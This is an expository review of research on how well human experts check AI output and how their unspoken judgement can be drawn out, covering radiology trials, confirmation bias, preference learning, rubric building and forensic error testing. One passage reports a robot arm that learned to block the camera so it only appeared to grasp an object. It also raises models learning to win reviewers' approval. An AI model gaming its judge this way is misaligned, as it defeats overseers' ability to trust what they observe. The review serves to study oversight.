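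The format of AI advice can also matter. Spitzer and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone, while the others saw advice from the model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the first diagnosis on it as their own in 63–80% of cases, compared with 25–31% for those who saw a single diagnosis and 30% for those who saw the reasoning.

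Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. Radiologists did resist wrong diagnoses better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but they did about as well when the diagnosis came with almost no explanation. The model was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of 20 diagnoses right instead of 15. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant benefit. The figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format. The pattern was similar among radiologists with more and less than 12 years' experience. A radiologist who rejected a diagnosis may have found a flaw in its reasoning or just felt that it didn't fit the scan, and the recorded answers don't show which.

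Doctors sometimes seem to notice that advice is poor without knowing a better answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases, saw a model's answer and then tried again. After a biased answer, their own diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. But they were much more likely to rate the biased answers as neutral or negative. Of the measures in these trials, these ratings come closest to recording a reviewer's unease separately from the reviewer's own solution. They could serve as a warning if reviewers gave them before learning the correct answer. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the ratings may reflect faults that the physicians could have put into words.

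Explanations are more useful when a reader can check them without outside knowledge. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which ask people to analyse short arguments. Participants who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With a language model's explanation, they agreed with 89.2% and corrected 47.5%, which still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The LSAT tests reasoning rather than legal experience, so the result is a poor guide to whether an experienced lawyer would sense a bad clause in an AI-drafted contract.

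None of these experiments used models that were trying to fool the particular people checking them, so reviewers might do worse against a model that had learned to win their approval.

### Why good predictions did not help radiologists

Reviewers can also fail to benefit from an AI system that is usually right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, hired 180 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible medical condition, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether to treat or follow up.

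The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates markedly towards the AI's, but did not improve their performance on average. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. They also helped in cases where the radiologists had been uncertain, but did harm where the radiologists had been certain.

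Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading. To see why the second mistake matters, suppose that a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks at the X-ray. For independent pieces of evidence, the rule for combining them is

odds of disease = prior odds × strength of own evidence × strength of AI's evidence

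Suppose the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction each favour disease by 3 to 1. If they draw on independent evidence, the combined odds are 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on the same image, the AI's prediction adds no information. The odds should then stay at 3 to 1, or 75%, because multiplying them would count the shadow twice.

The mathematics in the paper shows that a radiologist whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would still gain from it, just less than they could have. But a radiologist who counts the same evidence twice, once in their own judgement and once in the AI's, can end up worse off than without the AI. This mistake is easy to make with unspoken judgement, because people who can't say what they are reacting to can hardly tell whether the AI is using the same evidence.

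This result does not necessarily conflict with Dratsch's, in which radiologists followed the AI too readily, because people can undervalue an AI's advice on average and still follow it in many of the cases where it is wrong. The two experiments also presented the advice differently, one as a probability and the other as a finished rating.

The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. It contained the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI lacked this information because privacy rules had kept it out of the training data. As with Meehl's broken leg, anyone can write this information down, and a future system could use it. So the experiment showed that the radiologists had an advantage from extra information, but it did not test whether they also had an advantage they couldn't explain.

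The available ground truth would have made such an advantage hard to find. Most of the chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared participants' answers with the combined judgement of five senior chest radiologists. A participant who correctly sensed something that all five had missed would have been marked wrong. The researchers found similar results when they constructed the ground truth in other ways, but those also relied on radiologists' opinions.

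In the November 2025 version of their abstract, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Co-author Pranav Rajpurkar made a similar case for separate roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

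### Research that strengthens a mistaken belief

A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer might research the question. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 106 British freelancers who answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants estimated how likely each of two possible answers was to be correct, then revised their estimate after seeing GPT-4's answer. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

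GPT-4 answered about 75% of the questions correctly. Participants answered about 73% correctly with the guidance and about 74% without it. In total, they spent roughly 1,700 hours on research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, which is a reason to be slightly more confident. For example, if an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five, finding nothing should raise the chance to about 79%. But when research does expose a wrong answer, confidence should fall sharply. For someone who weighs evidence correctly, these falls outweigh the small rises, so average confidence in wrong answers should go down.

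Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Participants knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time and seem to have taken support for part of its answer as support for the whole. Their research still helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, so a few misleading ones could have had a large effect on the result. The research questions GPT-4 suggested were also weak, as specialists thought only 39% of those accompanying its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

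The same paper reanalyses a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Bowman's group thought that cross-examining the model had helped. But on factual questions, participants who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right, and those who exchanged none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

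That strategy can produce a gain without any checking. If a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions for certain and accepts the model's answers to the rest, and the model gets 70% of every kind of question right, the pair will score 79%. The gain disappears once the model also knows everything the person knows. The transcripts do not prove that cross-examination was useless, however, because the longer conversations may have been about harder questions.

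These reviewers mostly had no expertise in the subjects and relied on explicit research, so the experiment shows what happens when people have to check AI output without trained intuition. Recchia and colleagues caution that expert judges might do better. An experienced surgeon might immediately sense that an answer was wrong and know where to look for the reason.

### When people and AI do better together

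Researchers use the term complementarity when people and an AI system together outperform either alone. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

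More recent medical trials fit this pattern. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model a closer collaborator for 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. These trials scored the quality of diagnoses, which depends on both recognition and reasoning.

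Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a way for people to help an AI that was more accurate than they were. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, which careful human raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker agreed with these labels 87.7% of the time. People recruited online agreed 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

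The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The method worked because people were more accurate than the AI where it was least confident, which illustrates the earlier point that a second checker's value depends on catching what the first one misses.

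However, the method does not catch mistakes in sentences where the AI was more confident, because people never saw those sentences. By these figures, the AI misjudged about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 that people saw. An expert's sense that something is off would be most valuable for the other 125 or so, but sending every sentence to people would have lowered accuracy, because they were less accurate than the AI overall.

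Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When raters saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, despite warnings that it could be mistaken. Their average accuracy rose only when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations without any verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not fall on the others. With this help and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3%.

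By a later round, the same pool of raters had more experience, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a difference, and showing raters the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. An organisation that tests a form of assistance on new reviewers could therefore fail to notice that the same assistance makes them less accurate a few months later.

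The raters were ordinary online workers who compared sentences with written sources. Any intuition they had about suspicious claims was mixed with explicit checking, and the experiment did not measure the two separately. The result suggests showing experts the source material and withholding the AI's verdict until they have reached their own.

### Recognising AI text and judging AI research

People who often use language models for writing can recognise AI-written text very well. In a 2025 study, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked annotators to label 300 articles as human or AI-written and to explain each decision. The majority vote of five frequent users misclassified only one article.

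These people could explain a good part of their skill. They pointed to words that models overuse, but also to qualities such as originality and clarity, which are harder to turn into a rule. The study did not separate skill they could state from skill they could not. The reasons people give may not be what drives their judgement, as with the subjects in the shock experiment that Polanyi described. Researchers could test this by giving the written reasons to someone without the skill and measuring how close that person comes to the same accuracy.

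The frequent users had learned under nearly ideal conditions, because someone who asks a model for text knows immediately that a machine wrote it and may see hundreds of examples in a month. But people who can recognise AI text can't necessarily recognise bad text. A reviewer with this skill can pick out AI-written work for a second look, which is useful only if that work is more likely to be faulty.

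Experts were much less reliable as judges of AI-generated research ideas. In a first study, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that specialists in language processing rated a model's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. They then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources and asked reviewers to rate the results. Ratings fell more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's ideas no longer scored higher.

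The reviewers had to predict how ideas would turn out as projects, which experts tend to do badly. They also rarely learn whether their predictions were right, because most ideas go untried and a proper trial takes weeks. They scored the ideas on stated criteria such as novelty and excitement, so their ratings mixed reasoning with intuition, and the results don't show which of these the AI's ideas had misled.

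Research is easier to judge after someone has done it, especially for people who have worked on the same question. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported a test in which AI agents worked on two research questions from unpublished human work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. These authors had about as much relevant background as any reviewer could have. But we cannot calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate from two rejections, and people who have answered a question their own way may judge a different approach harshly. The test also did not separate the authors' detailed knowledge of the problem from any unspoken sense of what good work on it looks like.

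In mathematics, computers can now take over part of the judgement. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, so it catches the kind of subtle error that Terence Tao described, however polished the proof looks. Nobody needs a "smell" for whether the argument holds, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Mathematicians also have to judge whether the theorem was worth proving and whether the proof contains an idea that others can use. The checker gives them no feedback on those judgements, and feedback from other mathematicians' work may take years.

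## Methods for drawing out expertise that people cannot state

If nobody else can reproduce an expert's judgement, that expert can check only as much AI work as they have time to read. To apply the judgement more widely, researchers interview the expert, fit a formula to the expert's decisions, train a model on choices between pairs of outputs, or turn several experts' comments into written standards. Interviews and written standards depend on what experts can say, but formulas and trained models require only a record of what experts did, as CONCERN required only nurses' charting. They can therefore work even when experts cannot explain their decisions.

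### Interviews and the steps experts leave out

Interviewing experts became an industry in the 1980s, when companies built expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended treatment for blood infections, had several hundred such rules. Collecting rules was so slow that developers called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Part of the trouble was that developers asked experts for rules, because the software they had chosen stored rules, even where the experts' knowledge did not take that form. People who ask experts for rubric criteria may be making the same mistake.

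In a 1987 article, the psychologist Robert Hoffman compared interview methods by how many informative statements each produced per minute. Open-ended interviews did poorly. Experts revealed more when they worked on a task with less time or information than usual, or talked through unusually hard cases. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, a commentary from a company that built such systems, D'Agapeyeff disputed the common view that drawing out expertise is always onerous. He thought it could be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise.

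Gary Klein, who had studied the fire commanders, worked with colleagues to develop the critical decision method, an interview that never requires the expert to state a general rule. The expert chooses a real and unusual incident in which their experience mattered, and tells the story without interruption. The interviewer tells it back, and together they build a timeline and mark the points where the expert made a judgement. For each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard and what it brought to mind. Finally, the interviewer asks what would have changed the decision and what a beginner would have missed.

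Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could detect infections before blood tests confirmed them, but at first could not say how. When Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked about particular incidents, the nurses described a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So experts who at first cannot explain a judgement may be able to when asked about particular cases. But the subjects in Polanyi's shock experiment gave a false account of a sound judgement, and a nurse could too. The signs from an interview are therefore hypotheses, and somebody still has to test them against what happened to the patients.

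Without such questions, experts leave out a great deal. In 2012, Richard Clark and colleagues studied how ten trauma surgeons described an emergency procedure for placing a shunt in the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described it without a structured interview omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. One surgeon was interviewed and gave a much fuller account. The comparison is biased in favor of the interview, because the researchers based their standard of completeness on that surgeon's account, after another surgeon had approved it. The omissions also don't prove that the surgeons could not have stated the missing steps. They may have thought the steps too obvious to mention, and the interviewed surgeon evidently could state them when asked.

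*Expert Mind* (2026), a design for the energy industry, combines structured interviews with think-aloud sessions, in which experts talk while they solve a problem, and stores the results for a language model to retrieve. This makes an expert's knowledge easier to find, but only the part that the expert put into words.

### Formulas fitted to an expert's decisions

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) built formulas that outperformed clinicians without needing them to explain their judgments. He needed only their ratings of how psychotic 861 patients seemed and the 11 test scores behind each rating. Each formula consisted of the 11 weights that best predicted one clinician's ratings. He used the diagnoses from the patients' own clinics only to check the ratings and the formulas' predictions, not to build the formulas.

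The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula's predictions. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Goldberg also built formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, and they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. About 86 of a clinician's recorded verdicts were therefore often enough to build a formula that predicted better than the clinician, at least on a task where each case was described by 11 ready-made numbers.

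Researchers explain such results with the lens model, which treats both the truth and a person's judgement as depending on the same set of cues. A linear formula, meaning a weighted sum of the cues, predicts the truth, and another predicts the judgement. The person's accuracy is then

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- **Accuracy** is the correlation between the person's judgements and the truth.
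- **Re** is the correlation between the truth and the best linear prediction of it, so it shows how predictable the task is from the cues.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the person's judgements and the best linear prediction of them. It is low if the person is inconsistent or relies on something outside the formula.
- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the person weighs the cues in the way that best predicts the truth.
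- **C** is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if the person tends to depart from their own formula in the same direction as the truth departs from its formula, so it measures the validity of what the linear model leaves out.

If G is 0.9, Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0.2, the first part of the sum is 0.43 and the second is 0.10, for an accuracy of 0.53. A formula fitted to this person's judgements would have an accuracy of G × Re, or 0.54, because it is perfectly consistent but leaves out whatever C measures. The person would be more accurate than the formula only if C were above roughly 0.23.

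For the typical clinician in Goldberg's study, C was 0.08. The formula's perfect consistency raised its accuracy by about 0.07, but leaving out the unmodelled part lowered it by about 0.05. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians was a better way to remove inconsistency because it kept that part. The average reached 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a formula fitted to it, but averaging requires 29 people to judge every case.

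C is usually small. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers and found an average C of 0.05. People's average accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.64 for formulas fitted to their judgements. The final version (2008) covers 249 tasks. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cited an average of 0.08 from earlier research and left C out of their analysis because they considered that small enough to ignore.

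C was higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03), a difference that matters for oversight but does not show in the overall average. It was also higher when people worked out the cues themselves (0.13) than when researchers supplied them (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for the many experiments that did not report C, which lowers the average if the true values were positive. Even so, at the experts' average values of Re and Rs, a C of 0.17 adds only about 0.06 to accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth found that formulas had less of an advantage over more expert judges, but Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, a review of 35 studies, found no clear evidence that expertise made a difference.

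Experts may have a lot of tacit knowledge even when C is low, because the weights in the linear part may be tacit too. A clinician who uses 11 scores consistently may have no idea how much each one counts. Part of C may also come from facts that the judge could easily have stated but the researchers did not record, like Meehl's broken leg.

Researchers can sometimes find out what C consists of. Goldberg had tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used with this test, and found that only one was related to what the best linear formula missed, no more than chance would produce. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, reanalyzed Goldberg's data and looked instead for patterns in the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians gave extra weight to the highest scores, so one very high score on a psychotic scale counted for more than several moderate ones. Adding this pattern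 and a matching one for neurotic scales to the best linear formula raised its correlation with the diagnoses from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. Clinicians who relied more on the psychotic pattern also tended to have a higher C.

Here a researcher put into words a sound rule that was not among the clinicians' usual rules of thumb. But Ganzach also mentions a third pattern in the ratings that was unrelated to the diagnoses. A formula fitted to experts' decisions reproduces their mistakes along with their skill, and we can tell the two apart only by checking outcomes.

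For most AI output, the harder problem is that nobody has a list of cues. To fit a formula to a code reviewer's verdicts, someone first has to turn each code change into numbers. Interviews could help, because the choice of cues may matter more than their weights. Robyn Dawes argued in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that even formulas that weight every cue equally can predict better than people. So an expert who can name the right cues, and say whether each is a good or a bad sign, may have supplied most of what a formula needs.

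### Methods that language models infer from records

Language models can look for patterns in text without anyone first turning it into numbers. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this with online maths lessons for young children. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a child's mistake and condensed the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 conversations to GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. Each conversation included a child's mistake, with a reply from a novice and one from an expert.

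The researchers then had 456 people with no maths tutoring experience reply to children's mistakes, with or without a guide. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and they averaged the two scores.

| Guide that the novices received | Average shortfall behind experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any lessons | 0.48 |
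| Steps GPT-4o drew from the lessons, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Steps GPT-4o drew from the lessons, with no limit | −0.09 |

Only the guide drawn from the lessons without a limit clearly beat the interviews. When the model had to fit the same material into three steps, the guide did no better than the interviews. Developers of expert systems had similar trouble when they insisted on rules.

The title claims too much. The advantage over the interviews was mainly in caring, and the difference in usefulness could be due to chance. The successful guide told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, which is advice any expert tutor could state. The interview guide included encouragement only as one of ten strategies to choose from. The experiment shows that a record of behaviour can reveal something that interviews underemphasized, but it doesn't show that the experts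 were unable to state it.

GPT-4o also wrote the winning guide and graded the replies. The replies it wrote using the guide scored 0.68 points higher than those of the experts it had learned from, but nobody measured whether the children learned more. Goldberg's formulas also outperformed the people they were modeled on, but he scored them against patients' diagnoses.

### Learning from choices between two outputs

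A person who cannot describe good work, or give it a consistent score, may still be able to say which of two examples is better. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way to turn such choices into scores. Their formula gives the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is 1 higher, and 88% if it is 2 higher. Given a set of choices, a computer can find the scores that make those choices most probable. A reward model, usually a neural network, calculates the score from the output itself, so it can also score outputs that nobody has compared.

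In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, without having to explain why. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, trained the robot to earn high scores from it, and showed the person new clips of the result. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI reported that a scoring rule its researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

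In the same work, a robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The person's choices had rewarded what looked like success, which is another case of selection favouring what the judge overrates.

Developers later applied the method to language models. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI had people rank several answers to the same request, trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the language model. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely training has made the language model to write it, and adjusts the model so that preferred answers score higher. Developers also have AI systems compare answers using written principles, and use programmed tests where a computer can check the answer.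 Human choices are most needed where neither principles nor tests capture what makes an answer good.

These methods usually pool many people's choices, so the majority can outweigh an expert. Suppose nine raters out of ten prefer a polished answer to a plain one, while the tenth senses a serious flaw in the polished one. When fitted to these choices, the formula scores the flawed answer 2.2 higher than the plain one, and training then makes such answers more common. The formula also yields only differences between scores, so it can rank two bad reports without indicating that a reviewer should reject both.

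One method is to learn from one expert at a time. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a commercial system that treats each of a professional's corrections as a choice between two outputs. The system gives a human correction a weight of 1 and an automated judge's comparison a weight of 0.35. In a small demonstration, the average quality score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 after the system had turned the professional's material into explicit guidance. But a language model gave those scores before any human had checked the outputs, so they don't show that the system had captured the professional's judgement.

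A model trained on people's choices can learn preferences that nobody has stated. However, its predictions come without an explanation that a person could inspect.

### Different methods behind the same decisions

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that many different accounts of how a professional works will fit any finite set of observations, an objection that applies to every attempt to infer a method from behaviour. Suppose a code reviewer has rejected 50 long, untested changes and accepted 50 short, tested ones. "Reject long changes" and "reject untested changes" both fit all 100 verdicts. If the team then adopts an AI model that writes long changes with tests, the two rules lead to opposite verdicts.

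More records of the same kind would not settle the matter, because the reviewer would have to judge a long change with tests and a short one without. Even then, there may be no single correct rule, since people can switch between cues that usually occur together. Karelaia and Hogarth note that a formula with one fixed set of weights cannot represent such switching. Dawes's equal weights also show that a formula can predict well without resembling how anyone thinks.

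An organisation can ignore the objection if it only wants to predict what the reviewer would say about similar work, since either account is good enough for that. The objection becomes serious when the AI system changes, when developers train a system to satisfy the inferred account, or when a newcomer learns the account as the expert's method. The robot arm, for example, looked as if it was grasping when it was not.

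### Turning experts' judgement into written standards

Goldfarb and colleagues describe how Forum AI uses expert interviews to build an automated judge. Senior experts review the same AI answers and explain their verdicts, while interviewers ask about cues, comparisons and what would have changed the verdict. A small internal group turns the transcripts into standards, each with a rating scale and a space for reasons. Other experts then apply the standards independently. The team measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and revises the standards if alpha falls below 0.67. Once the standards are fixed, engineers adjust the automated judge to match the experts' labels as closely as possible.

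They tested the method on AI answers about the news. The last column gives F1, which combines the share of the judge's labels that were correct with the share of all correct labels that the judge found. A perfect judge scores 1.

| What the experts labelled | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Automated judge (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
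| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different measures, so the 0.97 does not mean that the judge agreed with experts better than the experts agreed with each other. The judge matched the experts much less closely on whole answers, where its overall scores for the quality of an answer's sources had a correlation of only 0.37 with theirs. All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which has a commercial interest in the method.

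Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents devise their own ways of rating sources without expert guidance. Chance-corrected agreement with experts on which sources were bad was 0.79 for the guided judge and 0.03 and 0.30 for the unguided agents' methods. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that experts draw tacit distinctions that are hard to infer from examples. But the experts had already put these distinctions into words. Their definition of a bad source included commercial content, informal sources and state-controlled outlets, and the unguided agents had not seen it. The comparison shows the value of telling a judge what the experts decided, but it gives little evidence about knowledge they could not state.

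Revising standards until raters agree may discard the knowledge that experts cannot state. Suppose two experts check 100 answers for political slant. Both flag the same 40, but the second expert also flags 20 more for a subtler slant that they sense but cannot explain. Alpha is then about 0.60, so the team revises the standard. If the new wording covers only the obvious kind of slant, both experts flag 40 answers and alpha rises to 1. The revised standard misses a third of the slanted answers if the second expert was right about the other 20, but removes a source of error if that expert was wrong. Alpha is 1 in either case, so the team would need other evidence to know which had happened.

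Goldfarb and colleagues do not discard every disagreement. A senior expert settles individual cases and could side with the more perceptive rater, while a larger group votes on more fundamental disputes. The researchers admit that settling on one label can hide important ambiguity, which they plan to record in future. The designers of the nurses' worry score made a similar choice when they left out knowing without a rationale.

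Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, write that experienced teachers judge qualities such as the coherence of an argument before they apply any formal criteria. They also cite evidence that markers differ widely even with detailed rubrics, and that the same marker may score the same work differently on another day. Their automated marker takes its criteria from official syllabuses and marking guidelines. This makes its marks easier to trace and defend, but leaves out any part of a teacher's early impression that those documents don't already express. An organisation could keep both the early impression and the traceable criteria by recording each expert's overall verdict before the expert sees the criteria.

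### Whether asking for reasons damages the judgement

Interviews and written standards both require experts to explain themselves, and Polanyi thought that people could spoil a skilled performance by attending to its parts. In 1991, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested a similar idea. Students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted and rated the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the tasters' ranking. The average was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

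Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people think of reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, and then adjust their preferences to fit. A reviewer who has to justify every rejection might similarly come to focus on faults that are easy to describe. But the students were not experts, and Wilson and colleagues had earlier found that giving reasons mainly changed the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject. The trained tasters had rated the jams on a list of qualities, so breaking a judgement into parts evidently doesn't ruin it for everyone.

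Describing something can also interfere with recognising it later, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Of those who then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, 38% picked him out of a line-up, compared with 64% of those who did something else. In 2014, a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment. Writing the description straight after the video lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, while writing it 20 minutes later, just before the line-up, lowered them by 16 points.

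So the effect is real, but it depends on timing. The psychologists Laura Mickes and John Wixted also pointed out that every line-up contained the robber, so the experiments could not show whether describing him made people worse at telling faces apart or just less willing to choose. In the terms used for reviewers, the detection rate fell, but nobody measured the false-alarm rate, so d-prime could have stayed the same.

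Joseph Melcher and Schooler found evidence in 1996 that the harm from describing a perception depends on how a person's skill compares with their vocabulary. Describing a wine made regular drinkers worse at recognising it afterwards, but it did not harm people with formal training in wine or people who rarely drank it. They explained this by suggesting that the regular drinkers had become better at tasting wine than at describing it. Many experienced reviewers may likewise be better at judging AI work than at explaining their judgements, although a small study of wine is weak evidence about code or reports.

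An organisation can record a reviewer's verdict and any unease before asking for reasons, as with the nurses' Worry Factor. This takes almost no extra effort and avoids most of the risk that giving reasons will influence the verdict, although the reasons might still influence the next one. Forum AI's raters give a label and a reason for each answer. An organisation that works this way could test whether giving reasons affects accuracy by having half of its raters give only labels, then comparing both groups' labels with known faults.

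## How to test a judge who gives no reasons

Other people can count how often an expert's verdicts are right, even when interviews and fitted formulas fail to reveal how the expert reaches them. Forensic scientists have done this for fingerprints. An examiner compares an often smudged or incomplete print from a crime scene with a clean print from a known person, and decides whether the same finger left both. Examiners rely on trained judgement rather than a numerical standard. For a long time people called the method infallible, although nobody had measured its error rate on a large scale.

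In its 2016 report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, PCAST, the council of scientists that advised the US President, explained how to test forensic methods. If a method consists of precisely defined steps, researchers can test each step. If it depends on human judgement, they have to treat it as a "black box" in the examiner's head, which means giving many examiners many problems with known answers and counting the errors. PCAST did not accept experience, certificates, confidence or agreement among colleagues as a substitute. It found no properly designed study of this kind for bite marks, and the existing studies suggested that examiners could not even agree whether an injury was a human bite.

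PCAST also wanted evidence about each examiner, because a method that works for most trained people may not work for all of them. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) had 173 volunteer examiners judge whether bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun. A few examiners made most of the errors. Reviewers of AI work may differ as much, so a good team average is weak evidence that any one member is accurate.

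Bradford Ulery and colleagues ran the first large test of fingerprint examiners, described in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The researchers knew which pairs matched. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, they searched a database of about 580 million fingers for prints that looked alike.

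The examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of them did so at least once. Yet 65% said they were unaware of ever having made that mistake since their training, so they evidently had not learned of such errors through their daily work. The two error rates differ partly by choice, since examiners regard a false match as the more serious error. A reviewer of AI-written code might reasonably make the opposite choice and reject some good work to keep out bad.

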